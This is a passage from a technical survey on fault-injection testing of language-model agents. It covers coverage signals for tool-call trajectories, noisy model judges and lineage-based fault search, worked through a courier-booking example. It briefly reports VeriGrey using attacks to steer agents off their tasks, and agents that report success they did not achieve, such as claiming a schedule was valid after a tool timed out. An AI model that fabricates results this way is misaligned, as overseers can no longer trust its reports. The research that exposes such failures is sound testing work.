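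The density formula also can't be applied directly to text. It needs states with a fixed number of values, such as the 17 that describe each state in CARLA, and it assumes that the present state contains everything that affects the next one. An agent's latest message doesn't meet that condition, because its next step may depend on a booking it made ten calls earlier. The whole transcript does, but then every run would count as new, as it would in StateAFL. Any novelty signal for agents first needs a way to convert trajectories into a form that can be compared.

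Reward is harder to replace. A driving policy's reward can fall before any collision, so the fuzzer can build on near misses, but an agent's pass-or-fail verifier gives no such warning. The staged distance to a double shipment could provide one, as could the share of repeated runs that succeed. Some policy testers instead train a model to predict failure, but *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes that two such tools, STARLA and Indago, need runs already labelled as passes or failures. A search with a few hundred agent runs may have too few failures to train such a model.

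MDPFuzz changes only the start of a run because altering a later state could produce a sequence that would never occur in reality. This restriction matters less for agents. A real tool can fail at any call, so a search can mutate the fault schedule instead.

Retraining an agent would also require examples of correct actions. When a reply from courier P is lost, one correct action is to look up the booking before making another, and a person could label a few such cases by hand. The retrained agent should then be tested on fault schedules from a different search, and on runs without faults to check that it hasn't started looking up bookings that P has already confirmed.

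## Coverage signals in the trajectories of language-model agents

AFL can save an input as soon as it reaches a new edge, because the program will take that edge again on the same input and a new edge usually means new behaviour. An agent's trajectory has no obvious counterpart to an edge. Its messages, tool calls and replies nearly all differ a little from run to run, so the tester has to decide which differences count as new behaviour. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists criteria for trajectory coverage among the open problems in agent testing, although several groups have proposed some.

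A coverage signal for a fault search has to meet four requirements. It should stay the same when the agent repeats a run and change when the agent recovers from a fault in a new way. It shouldn't saturate, or stop registering anything new, while damaging fault schedules remain undiscovered. The runs it marks as new should lead to new failures more often than other runs do.

### How much agents vary with no fault

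In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much agents' behavior varies across repeated runs of the same task. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs. A typical task was to find an email, look up its sender and schedule a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models.

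Yagubyan compares two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from one. In the replacement task, the sequences O, P and O, C, P differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Yagubyan compares the arguments of two calls by dividing the number of values they share by the number of distinct values across both calls. Two bookings with the same address but different delivery notes share one value out of three and score 0.33.

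The average was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. The agents' final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Depending on the model, ten runs of a task produced 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences on average. A search that saved every new sequence would therefore save 7% to 26% of the nine runs after the first, even though no run had a fault. These tasks took only two or three calls on average, and longer ones leave more room for variation. All six models have newer successors, so a tester should measure this variation again for the agent under test.

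Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, but setting it to 0 doesn't make runs identical. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that pairs of coding-agent runs at temperature 0 diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. In one pair, only the first 93 tokens (pieces of words) the model wrote were the same.

*ContractBench* (2026) came much closer to repeatable runs by combining temperature 0 with a simulated clock and seeded randomness. Most model-task pairs gave bit-identical results in all three runs, and 25 of the tasks were essentially deterministic. Most of the variation came from eight other tasks, and it arose when the agent was working against expiring data or a request limit. A fault search deliberately creates such pressure, so measuring noise in runs without faults probably underestimates the noise in runs with them.

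### Branches in the code around the model

The simplest signal to collect is branch coverage of the harness, the ordinary code that builds the prompts, parses the model's tool calls and runs them. Like the model's own code, this code runs much the same way whatever the agent does. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that runs the same harness code whether it reads a file or overwrites it. In the replacement task, a timeout at O and a timeout at P would run the same error-handling branch, so coverage would grow only at the first timeout.

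Branch coverage remains useful for testing the harness itself. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined branch conditions that depend on the model's output. Of 165 conditions that handle tool actions, existing tests exercised every outcome for only 63 (38%) and at least one outcome for 101. The untested branches may contain bugs that a malformed tool call would expose.

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer for applications made of several cooperating agents. Across 16 applications, its tests ran an average of 94.2% of the statements and 81.7% of the branches. The team attributes most of the missed branches to redundant error handling and to special cases such as unusual symbols or numbers. FLARE does not inject tool faults, and a search that did might reach some of this error handling.

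### Transitions between tool calls

A pair of successive tool calls is the closest counterpart to AFL's edge. The harness can label each call with the tool's name and whether it returned a result or an error, add a start and an end, and collect the different pairs. The clean run of the replacement task is

start → O ok → P ok → end,

which has three transitions. If O fails and the agent turns to C, the run is

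start → O error → C ok → P ok → end.

The earlier run already contained the last transition, so this one adds three.

One of the three transitions, start → O error, gives no information about the agent because the harness caused it. A fault at any new place would create a similar transition even if the agent ignored the fault. A search should therefore give credit only for the transitions that follow the fault. Here those are O error → C ok and C ok → P ok, which show that the agent can find the address elsewhere and continue.

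Coverage soon stops increasing on a small task. Suppose the agent always tries O before C and P before Q, never retries, and gives up when both tools of a pair fail. The 16 possible fault sets lead to seven distinct runs, which contain 14 distinct transitions, and six of those runs are enough to cover all 14.

| Tools that fail | New transitions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| O | 3 | 6 |
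| P | 3 | 9 |
| O and P | 1 | 10 |
| O and C | 2 | 12 |
| P and Q | 2 | 14 |

The seventh run, with faults at O, P and Q, adds no coverage because all its transitions have occurred before. Pairs record only which call followed which, so a search that relies on them undervalues combinations of familiar faults. Recording whole sequences would avoid this, but a long task has far more possible sequences than pairs.

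Transitions also miss silent faults. An old address from O adds no new transitions, and the double shipment through P and Q produces the same transitions as a harmless refusal by P.

Adding detail to the labels makes every run look new if, for example, the agent words its delivery note differently each time and O's replies include the current time.

| Label on each call | New transitions in a second clean run | New transitions when O fails |
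|---|---|---|
| Tool | 0 | 2 |
| Tool and outcome | 0 | 3 |
| Tool, outcome and exact arguments | 2 | 4 |
| Tool, outcome, exact arguments and full reply | 3 | 4 |

In the last row, all three transitions in the clean run and all four in the recovery are new, so the signal doesn't distinguish a recovery from a rewording.

A tester can detect this before the search begins by applying the Good–Turing estimate f₁/n to repeated clean runs, where f₁ is the number of sequences seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. If eight of ten clean runs go O, P, one goes C, P and one goes O, C, P, then f₁ is 2, and the chance that the next clean run looks new is about 2/10. If the signal includes exact arguments and full replies, all ten runs differ and the estimate is 10/10.

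#### Transition signals in use

VeriGrey is the clearest test of tool calls as feedback. It uses attacks to steer agents away from their tasks, but its feedback could also serve a fault search. It saves an input if the resulting sequence of tool calls is new, then gives that input one extra mutation each for a new tool, a new transition and a new sequence. With GPT-4.1, in 97 campaigns of at most 100 runs each, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of its goals with feedback and 59.6% without it. On the hardest goals, it achieved 43.3% with feedback and 21.6% without it.

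That is encouraging because 100 runs is practical for an agent tester. But VeriGrey also gives the record of tool calls to the language model that writes its new inputs, so some of the gain may come from that extra information rather than from the choice of which inputs to save. VeriGrey's labels also include the calls' arguments, so some of the sequences it counted as new may have differed only in details such as a file offset.

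Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, instead take their list of transitions from the program. They extract the agents, the tools each agent may or may not use, and the agents each may hand work to. Ten workflows gave 403 items to cover, 65 of them permitted tool uses. For each item, a language model writes a user request meant to trigger it. If the recorded run shows that the request didn't trigger the item, the model tries again, up to five attempts in all.

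This covered 54 of 75 permitted tool uses according to the paper's abstract, but 45 of 65 according to its results section. The second count matches the paper's list of workflows. About 30% were uncovered by either count, and each result comes from a single run of the evaluation.

A declared list of tools has a known total, which is an advantage over recorded transitions. An agent may use some of the uncovered tools only when another tool fails, as it does C and Q in the replacement task. A fault would reliably make the agent use them, but no wording of the request would. However, the list for that task has only four tools. The clean run covers two, and single faults at O and P cover the others, so the signal saturates after three runs.

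Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, measures coverage as the number of whole decision paths seen divided by an estimate of the total. The estimate is Chao1, the formula Böhme used for program paths. If 20 runs produce six paths, four of them seen once and one seen twice, the estimated total is 6 + 4²/2 = 14 and coverage is 43%. If the next run finds a seventh path, the estimate rises to 7 + 5²/2 = 19.5 and coverage falls to 36%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can drop in this way. A fault search should therefore reward new paths directly instead of increases in the percentage.

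### Arguments, replies and the tools' records

Exact arguments vary too much to be useful as a coverage signal, but a tester can sort them into classes. AgentAssay does this by checking whether any run has called a tool with a value at or near each end of a parameter's range, such as an empty list or a string of the maximum length. The check requires no knowledge of the task, but the agent chooses its own arguments, and in the replacement task it has no reason to send a courier an extreme value.

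A class that reflects the task would be more informative. For example, the harness could label each booking by whether the address is the customer's current one. This label would change when O returns an old address but not when the agent rewords its note. In Yagubyan's clean runs, variation in arguments did not significantly predict failure (r = 0.12), probably because most of it was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. That result doesn't carry over to stale data, which causes failures by putting a wrong value in an argument. However, someone has to think of a task-specific class for every task.

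The harness can also hash the environment, as StateAFL does with a server's memory. AgentAssay describes a state by the agent's position in the program, the values of its variables and a hash of recent conversation, and then merges similar states into groups. Its coverage score is

1 − e^(−n/λ),

where n is the number of groups seen and λ is the number expected for that type of agent. With λ = 50, the first 50 groups bring the score to 63% and the next 50 to 86%. The score depends on the guess for λ, so 63% doesn't mean that 37% of the states remain. The hash of the conversation also causes trouble unless the grouping removes it, because agents almost never write the same text twice.

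A fault search would do better to hash only the tools' records, leaving out booking numbers and times. After the clean run, the couriers' records contain one parcel on its way to the current address. They contain the same thing when O fails and the agent uses C, so this signal doesn't register the recovery. A parcel sent to an old address or a second parcel does change the records. Transitions and records therefore each register differences that the other misses, and a search could save a schedule when either is new.

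Hashed records would saturate even sooner than transitions, because a task with one parcel can end in only a few ways. Hashing after every call, as SGFuzz does with named variables, would capture more of the intermediate states on the way to a failure, such as a stored booking whose confirmation never reached the agent.

### Embeddings and activations

An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A tester could embed each step of a trajectory, cluster the steps, and use each step's cluster in place of the tool's name. This would pick up changes in what the agent writes between calls, such as a decision to check for duplicates.

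The signal then depends on the number of clusters, because n labels allow n² + 2n transitions, counting those from the start and to the end. Eight labels, enough for four tools with two outcomes each, give 80 transitions, while 20 clusters give 440 and 100 clusters give 10,200. With few clusters, a new recovery may be grouped with an old one. If there are many, a few hundred runs won't cover all the transitions, and ordinary rewording will keep producing new ones. The clustering threshold could be set from repeated clean runs, as in StateAFL.

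As with StateAFL's threshold, opposite statements about a booking can end up in the same cluster. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) compares agents' actions using natural language inference, which checks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another and so could tell such statements apart. The method measures how far repeated runs of an agent diverge, but it is untested as a coverage signal.

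AgentAssay offers some evidence that a short vector can hold more information than a pass or a fail. It condenses each run into what Bhardwaj calls a behavioural fingerprint. He reports that tests on these fingerprints detected changed behaviour 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail tests never did. The fingerprint tests compare groups of runs from two versions of an agent. Deciding whether a single run is new is harder, because there is no group to average out the noise.

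Activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, would show changes that never reach the agent's messages. Neuron coverage doesn't scale well to language models. *RACC* (2026) attributes this to the amount of computation and proposes measuring coverage along selected directions in the model's internal representation. It was designed to test whether a model responds safely, not for runs with tools. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an API generally don't give. Two clean runs also contain different text, so their activations differ, and the tester would still have to decide which differences matter.

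### Behaviour categories and FLARE

A language model can also identify which kinds of behaviour a trajectory contains. FLARE uses this approach on applications built with AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems. One of these applications, ShortsMaker, has script writer, voice actor, graphic designer and director agents that work together to make a video.

FLARE first reads the application's source code. For each agent, it lists the separate tasks that the agent's prompt and tools imply, plus three kinds of misbehaviour: saying nothing useful for three turns, continuing after the work is done, and drifting away from the assigned job. It also lists every legal order in which the agents can speak. In ShortsMaker, a fixed workflow allows one order. If the agents may speak freely, there are two, because the voice actor and the designer can swap places.

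FLARE measures two kinds of coverage. Intra-agent coverage is the share of listed behaviours that have occurred. A language model matches the log to the list to identify them. Inter-agent coverage is the share of legal speaking orders that have occurred. Before comparing a run with the legal orders, FLARE merges consecutive messages from the same agent and ignores the order of independent steps, which removes some harmless variation.

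In FLARE, a test case consists of a user request, the models' settings and the initial speaking order. FLARE doesn't change the request, because that would change what counts as a correct result. It picks one agent and changes that agent's temperature, underlying model, both or neither. It also changes the speaking order when the application allows free discussion. If the run raises either coverage measure, FLARE increases the chances of choosing that test case and that type of mutation again by a fixed step. Otherwise it lowers both chances.

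Hui and colleagues compared FLARE with three other fuzzers, two designed for Python programs and one for prompting language models.

| Measure | FLARE | Best of the other fuzzers |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-agent coverage | 96.9% | 87.4% |
| Intra-agent coverage | 91.1% | 90.1% |

FLARE's average inter-agent coverage is close to 100%, because it covered every legal order in 15 of the 16 applications and half of the legal orders in the other. One application going from 0% to 100% raises the average by 6.25 points, so FLARE's lead of 9.5 points is equivalent to about one and a half applications. The chess simulation alone contributed 6.25 of those points, since FLARE covered every legal order there and the other fuzzers covered none.

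For behaviour within agents, Hui and colleagues found no significant difference between FLARE and the other methods. They suggest that the agents are so simple that ordinary runs cover their basic tasks. With the three kinds of misbehaviour excluded, FLARE and the prompt fuzzer both reached 100% coverage. The abstract reports 91.1%, but the 16 scores in the results table average 91.4%.

Even the small remaining gap may not mean much. On an application that writes financial reports, the four fuzzers scored 95%, 86.7%, 92.3% and 94.1%. The simplest fractions that give these figures are 19 of 20, 13 of 15, 12 of 13 and 16 of 17, and no single list of a plausible length would give all four. The language model apparently drew up a different list for each fuzzer, which would mean the percentages don't measure the same thing.

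FLARE's abstract reports 56 failures specific to multi-agent systems, while its results section reports 61 in total because it includes five ordinary crashes. Of the 56, 25 are failures to carry out a task, 16 involve tool use, 11 involve ending the run and four involve speaking order. The introduction counts the crashes twice by reporting 61 multi-agent failures plus five crashes.

The other fuzzers found between two and six crashes and none of the 56, but they can recognise only crashes. FLARE has one language model compare each log with the application's specification and another check the verdict, so the comparison shows the value of a better oracle. To measure the value of coverage guidance, Hui and colleagues would have needed to compare FLARE with a version that used the same oracle but chose test cases at random.

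When GPT-4.1 was replaced with Gemini 3 Pro as the model that runs FLARE's analysis, inter-agent coverage fell to 90.6% and intra-agent coverage to 81.6%, but the number of multi-agent failures found rose to 67. The FLARE paper attributes the extra failures to Gemini's better comprehension. It also describes coverage as stable, although the figures it cites appear to be for statements and branches. The ten-point drop from changing the judge model is far larger than the one-point gap between FLARE and the prompt fuzzer.

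#### Judges that make mistakes

A model that labels trajectories adds its own noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a framework for testing agents that work with images, ran its judge three times on identical trajectories. The measured success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for one model and 0.79 for another. Repeating the agents' runs in full gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70. These deviations are small, but a stable average can hide labeling mistakes that cancel out.

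False reports accumulate in a coverage record, because a behaviour stays covered once any run has received the label. If a judge wrongly reports a behaviour in 2% of runs, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report in 100 runs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%. The search would then stop targeting that behaviour even though no run had shown it.

*Skill Coverage* (2026) describes a better procedure for labelling whether a run exercised the rules in an agent's written instructions. People label a sample, and the researchers check that they agree with one another. The judge then labels the same sample, and the researchers freeze its prompt and use it on the rest only if it agrees with the people. Each label must cite evidence from the run, such as a tool call or a file. In FLARE's evaluation, people checked the extracted specifications and found 61 of 64 parts correct, but they didn't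 check the labels its coverage depends on.

For a fault search, the list of behaviours is a bigger problem than the judge. If the list contains "find the customer's address" and "book a courier", a clean run covers both, so the recovery through C adds no coverage. A tester could add entries such as "uses another source after an error", but the search should discover those recoveries itself.

FLARE's results still support injecting tool faults. Seven of its 16 tool failures occurred because the application couldn't recover from a tool error that arose on its own. In one, an agent wrote a script that needed a nonexistent software package, and the error ended the whole task.

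### Whether new behaviour leads to new failures

Several studies connect variation between runs with failure. Yagubyan split model-task pairs in half by how similar their tool sequences were from run to run. The more consistent half passed 90.2% of runs, and the other half passed 61.2%. The correlation was modest (r = 0.32). Part of it comes from the scoring, because a run fails if it skips a required tool, and skipping a tool in only some runs also makes the sequences less similar.

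Mehta, in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require several searches. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where the runs produced at most two different action sequences, and 41% to 65% where they produced four or more. Mehta reports that the gap remains after controlling for difficulty. Consistency detected failures with a score of 0.62 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Consistency Amplifies* (Mehta, 2026) found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet varied less than GPT-5 over ten coding tasks and solved more of them, 58% against 32%. A comparison of so few models can't show that consistency was the reason.

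These studies measure disagreement among runs of one task, whereas a coverage signal marks a single run as new. They support a related method, in which the search can run a fault schedule more times if the agent handles it differently from run to run, even when every run so far has succeeded.

Direct evidence on coverage is more limited. Bhardwaj argues, by analogy with code, that a set of tests with higher coverage in every category should find more faults on average if the faults are distributed in certain ways. That condition matters a great deal, because a set that uses tools O, C and P and one that uses O, P and Q both cover three of four tools, and which one finds a given bug depends on where the bug is. VeriGrey's comparison is stronger evidence because it counted goals achieved, though it involved attacks and only one type of signal.

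The table compares the candidates on the four tests, using the replacement task as the example. Where no experiment exists, the entries are predictions based on how each signal works.

| Signal | Repeats on identical runs | Grows when the agent uses C | Saturation | Link to failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness branches | Mostly | Only at the first error of its kind | Very early | Harness bugs only |
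| Tool transitions | Mostly, with coarse labels | Yes | After six runs | VeriGrey's gain of 11 points |
| Exact arguments | No | Yes, but so does rewording | Never | None found in clean runs |
| Task-specific argument classes | Yes | No | Early | Untested |
| Tools' records | Yes, without times and booking numbers | No | Early | Untested |
| Embedding clusters | Depends on their number | Depends on their number | Depends on their number | Untested |
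| Activations | No, unless grouped | Unknown | Unknown | Untested for agents with tools |
| Judged categories | As reliable as the judge | Only if the list includes it | Almost at once in FLARE | Failures rose as coverage fell with a new judge |

Transitions with coarse labels, together with the tools' records, are the most promising place to start, because both take little compute to collect and neither needs a judge. The search must begin with enough clean runs to establish what the agent does without faults. If a transition occurs in one clean run out of ten, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the same number needed to catch a failure that rare. At MCP-Injector's pace, 29 runs take about 75 minutes.

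The harness should compare only the part of each run after the first fault. Yagubyan found that 60% of divergences between runs began in the first two steps, and a difference that appears before a fault can't be a response to it. When a new transition appears, the search should save both the fault schedule and a snapshot of the run at the fault. If the agent reacts that way only one time in five, replaying the schedule alone usually won't reproduce the transition.

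## The lineage of an agent's success and the faults that defeat it

A new transition between tool calls shows that an agent reacted differently to a fault, but not whether its success depended on that reaction. A search that used the lineage of the success could directly target the faults that remove everything the outcome depends on, as Molly does for protocols and Netflix's service does for requests.

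As of late 2026, no published system appears to choose an agent's faults this way, although several do part of it. Seyedghorban and colleagues trace runs and inject faults in one system, but the tester's configuration determines the faults. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites lineage-driven fault injection and compares disturbed runs with clean ones, but takes its faults from a fixed list. Other tools work backward from a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns the rest, and attributes the failure to that step if the new run succeeds. ErrorProbe, described in the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), follows dependencies back from the symptom of a failure. Starting from an agent's success is therefore a design proposal, though researchers have measured several of the steps it needs.

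### Finding which results a success used

A log can show that an agent received a tool's reply before it made a call, but not that the call would have been different without the reply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, that establishing this requires rerunning the agent, removing the reply, injecting a fault or tracking how information flows.

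The simplest lineage follows the data flow in the log. A model normally reads its whole transcript before each step, so every earlier reply flows into every later call. In the clean run of the replacement task, the agent books courier P after reading the reply from the orders service O, which gives the support {O, P}. If the agent had also checked the address in the customer database C, the support would be {O, C, P}, even though O and P are enough. After thirty calls, the support would include nearly every tool the agent has used.

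Including too much in the lineage is a less serious mistake than leaving something out. With C in the support, the clause is (O ∨ C ∨ P) instead of (O ∨ P), and the search wastes runs on a fault at C. If the lineage left out O, the clause would be (P), and the search would never try a fault at O alone.

Matching values gives a narrower lineage. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training data for tool-using models, links each argument of a call to the earlier user message or tool reply that supplied the same value. In the replacement task, it would link the address in the booking to the address in O's reply. *AgentTrails* (2026) builds a similar graph from recorded tool calls. It separates exact matches from links based on similar meaning and links edited by a language model, so a tester can decide which to trust. Its early evaluation uses ten hand-annotated traces.

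Value matching misses any influence that doesn't copy a value. If O's reply states that the part is under warranty and the agent therefore ships it free, the booking request need not mention the warranty. Matching also misses values that the agent rewrites, such as "12 High St" for "12 High Street". Looser rules can catch these rewrites, but they also create false links. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) measured this trade-off in an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, checking how often names from the pages it had read appeared in its next query. Names that set relevant pages apart appeared in full 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only on irrelevant pages. When any word of a name counted as a match, the figures were 14.4% and 8.2%, because words such as "lake" turn up in queries anyway.

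A harness can also prompt the agent to name its sources. *TRACER* (2026) includes a benchmark that tests whether agents can name the tool reply behind each sentence of an answer. Wang and colleagues rate such self-reports as the weakest kind of record, because a model may cite a page it didn't use or fail to cite something it did.

The most direct method is to remove a result and rerun the agent from that point. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did this for 23,322 page readings from a sample of 1,000 questions. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first page the agent read gave only the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but without it the agent wouldn't have known whose party to look up. Removing the page reveals this dependence, which a search for the answer's text in the page would miss. Removing the typical page did not change the answer, the next query or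 the number of turns, so a lineage built from the log alone would include many results that made no difference.

Removing one result at a time fails when two results supply the same fact. If O and C both returned the address, deleting just one reply changes nothing, and a tester might conclude that neither mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps, though its validation uses synthetic data with known causes.

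The model may also know a fact already, from its training or from earlier in the conversation. If the customer typed the address into the request, the agent succeeds even with O's reply deleted and without calling C. The support is then {P}, and no fault at O or C can remove the address. Value matching would find the address in the user's message, but it can't trace a fact to the model's training. A success also needs checking when value matching finds no source for the address, because the agent may have guessed it or remembered an old one.

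Removing a step can also change the steps that follow. In one experiment, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) deleted the action a web-browsing agent had chosen and reran the agent. At the next step, the agent made the same choice in both runs in only 28.1% of pairs. A difference in the final outcome can therefore come from the missing result, the later choices it affected, or chance.

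Rerunning from a snapshot keeps the earlier steps fixed only if the snapshot is complete. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) restored snapshots of 24 states in an environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position of the random number generator that decided which calls failed, and saving that position removed every difference. The final outcomes agreed even where the runs differed. A harness should therefore compare a restored run with the original step by step, since copies can agree with one another and outcomes can match even when the snapshot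 is incomplete.

### Solving the replacement task

Let a variable be true when a service fails for the whole run, and assume for now that the agent always behaves the same way. Each successful run adds one clause.

| Run | Services that fail | Services the success used | Clause added | Smallest sets left | Sets not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | O, P | (O ∨ P) | {O}, {P} | 12 of 16 |
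| 2 | O | C, P | (C ∨ P) | {P}, {O, C} | 10 |
| 3 | P | O, Q | (O ∨ Q) | {O, P}, {O, C}, {P, Q} | 8 |
| 4 | O and P | C, Q | (C ∨ Q) | {O, C}, {P, Q} | 7 |

The full condition for failure is

(O ∨ P) ∧ (C ∨ P) ∧ (O ∨ Q) ∧ (C ∨ Q) = (O ∧ C) ∨ (P ∧ Q).

The first and third clauses together mean that O fails or both couriers fail. The second and fourth mean that C fails or both couriers fail. All four therefore hold only if both address services fail or both couriers do. The seven remaining sets are these two pairs and the larger sets that contain them, so four runs have taken the place of 16. Running the two pairs would confirm them, but an agent with no source for the address may not have had a fair test.

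The fourth run tests something new, even though the second shows that C can replace O and the third shows that Q can replace P. Both replacements should work together in a program that finds the address and books the courier in separate steps, but an agent reads both errors in the same transcript and may give up after the second error.

### When an intact path is not enough

Molly's programs are deterministic, so an intact path guarantees success. An agent with an intact path usually has a good chance of succeeding, but it can still fail.

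Zhou and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They built teams of agents in three arrangements and applied 15,882 faults to the messages between agents across 100 tasks. In two arrangements, including a simple chain, the worker's findings reached the final decision by one route. The third, called Flat, had a second route that carried the same findings directly. When the message handing over the findings was lost, Flat succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than the simple chain. When the loss came before the routes split, the difference was under 0.7 points. In a smaller test in which the fault reached every route, none of the 18 runs in either arrangement succeeded.

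Lineage predicts this pattern, though part of it follows from the scoring. On some tasks, a run passes only if the expected evidence reaches the final decision, so a run that loses the evidence fails even if its answer is right. The second route is also built into the workflow, whereas the agent in the replacement task has to decide to use C.

In the team's web administration tasks, an agent that lost a page of results could sometimes read a later one. All 28 runs that received no later page, and so had no other path to the information, failed. Of the 82 that did receive one, 74 (about 90%) succeeded, so a remaining path did not guarantee success.

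One success with O down therefore shows that the agent can use C, but it may not do so next time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in five takes 14 straight successes, so the four runs in the table become 56, which would take about two and a half hours at Iannillo and colleagues' pace. Running all 16 sets 14 times would take nearly ten hours.

Retries can hide a fallback. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiments, agents treated every fault as temporary and repeated the call with small changes. If O fails for only one call, the retry succeeds and the run never reveals the fallback C. If O stays down, the agent may reach its call limit before it tries anything else. A search for fallbacks should therefore inject lasting faults and treat a brief fault as a separate entry.

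An agent may also improvise. With O and C both down, it could ask the customer for the address or find it in courier P's record of an earlier delivery. Molly would then add a clause for the new path and drop {O, C} from its list. But if the agent asks the customer in only one run out of ten, the other nine still fail, and a single success would have led Molly to drop a set of faults that usually defeats the agent. An agent with a general tool, such as a command line, also has no fixed list of paths, so the argument that the search must end no longer applies.

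#### Successes that did not happen

Agents sometimes report success without achieving it. In one run of *AgentCheck*, a Llama model called a tool that checks whether a job schedule is valid, and the harness made the call time out. The agent still reported that the schedule was valid.

For a lineage search, believing such a claim is worse than missing one failure. Suppose both couriers are down and the agent announces that it has booked the part. The only service that this "success" used is O, so the search adds the clause (O), and the condition becomes

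((O ∧ C) ∨ (P ∧ Q)) ∧ O = (O ∧ C) ∨ (O ∧ P ∧ Q).

The set {P, Q} is no longer a solution, so one false report has removed a real way of breaking the task.

The oracle should therefore use the couriers' records and ignore the agent's account. Asking a second model to classify the run is a weaker check. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that two model judges agreed only moderately on what an agent had done (κ = 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Comparing the agent's answer with a known correct one gave a κ of 0.91. The paper also describes 30 tasks with built-in alternative recovery paths, which would be good for testing whether a lineage search finds those paths.

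#### Faults that do harm without removing a path

When a lost reply from P leads to a double shipment, the formula still predicts success because a support remains through Q. One fault has broken a task that should take two faults to break. The lineage explains why at least one parcel is on its way, but the verifier requires exactly one, which also depends on the absence of a second booking. The same difficulty arises when Molly is used to explain why a fact is absent.

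Faults can easily cause repeated actions if nothing prevents them. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed recorded model outputs through software that carries out an agent's tool calls, and either interrupted calls after they had taken effect or delivered the same request twice. The action was repeated in 117 of 200 runs without safeguards and in none with all safeguards on. In a separate test with lost or late replies, it was repeated in 66 of 100 runs without safeguards and again in none with all of them on.

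The figure of 66 depends on the mix of actions. All 32 runs that added an alert and all 34 that updated a ticket repeated the action. None of the 34 runs that changed a case's status did, because the target checked the current status and refused the second request. Since Xu froze the model's outputs, the experiment can't measure how often an agent would look up a booking before trying again.

One of the safeguards was idempotency, meaning that the target recognises a repeated request by its identifier and doesn't act on it twice. When Xu switched off the step that checks the target's records after an interruption, idempotency still prevented any repeated actions, but the software couldn't tell in any of the known cases whether the action had taken effect. If courier P recognised duplicates, a retry at P would be safe, but a booking at Q would still send a second parcel, because Q has no record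 of P's booking.

A search can cover these cases by giving P two variables, one for refusing the booking and one for storing it and losing the reply. SequenceFI's payment example needs the same distinction. The harness then uses runs, rather than the formula, to determine which of the two faults breaks the agent.

Adding a fault can make a failing run pass. If P's reply is lost while Q is down, the agent may stop there, and exactly one parcel ships. So a run that passes with two faults doesn't show that the agent would pass with either fault alone.

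### Which guarantees survive

Every failure that the search reports is still a real run in which the agent failed, but the fault may not be the cause, since agents also fail runs without faults. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests explanations of failed runs, controls for this by restoring the state before a chosen step, replaying the agent's own action there, and letting the agent continue afresh. A fault search can do the equivalent by restoring the state before a tool's reply, delivering the normal reply in some continuations and the fault in others, and comparing the failure rates. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) uses a similar control. It compares the state an agent reaches after a fault with the one the same model reaches without it, and judges the result against the agreement between two fault-free runs.

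AgentCheck already automates much of this comparison. It records a clean run and saves every tool reply. It then reruns the agent, answering matching calls from the saved replies but changing exactly one reply. Calls that weren't in the clean run, such as a first call to C, go to the live tool. Rerunning 36 scenarios against the saved replies gave the same pass or fail result every time, but those agents ran at temperature 0 for at most ten steps, and longer runs may vary more.

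AgentCheck could supply the second and third runs in the replacement task but not the fourth, because it injects one fault at a time. Its pass counts also don't measure fallbacks. An agent passes a timeout test if it admits the problem and invents nothing, whether or not it finishes the task another way. AgentCheck's experiment with automatic retries is more relevant to redundancy. Retries raised the weakest agent's passes on timeouts from three out of ten to all ten, but didn't help with stale data, because a stale reply doesn't trigger a retry.

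Molly's certificate doesn't carry over to agents, but a weaker guarantee can replace it. Suppose a tester has run the agent many times with the fault set T and wants to know about a larger set D, which adds faults at other tools. Until the agent first calls one of those tools, nothing distinguishes a run under D from a run under T. If it never calls them, the extra faults have no effect. Therefore

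failure rate under D ≤ f + t,

where f is the probability that a run under T fails, and t is the probability that it succeeds but calls at least one of the newly faulted tools.

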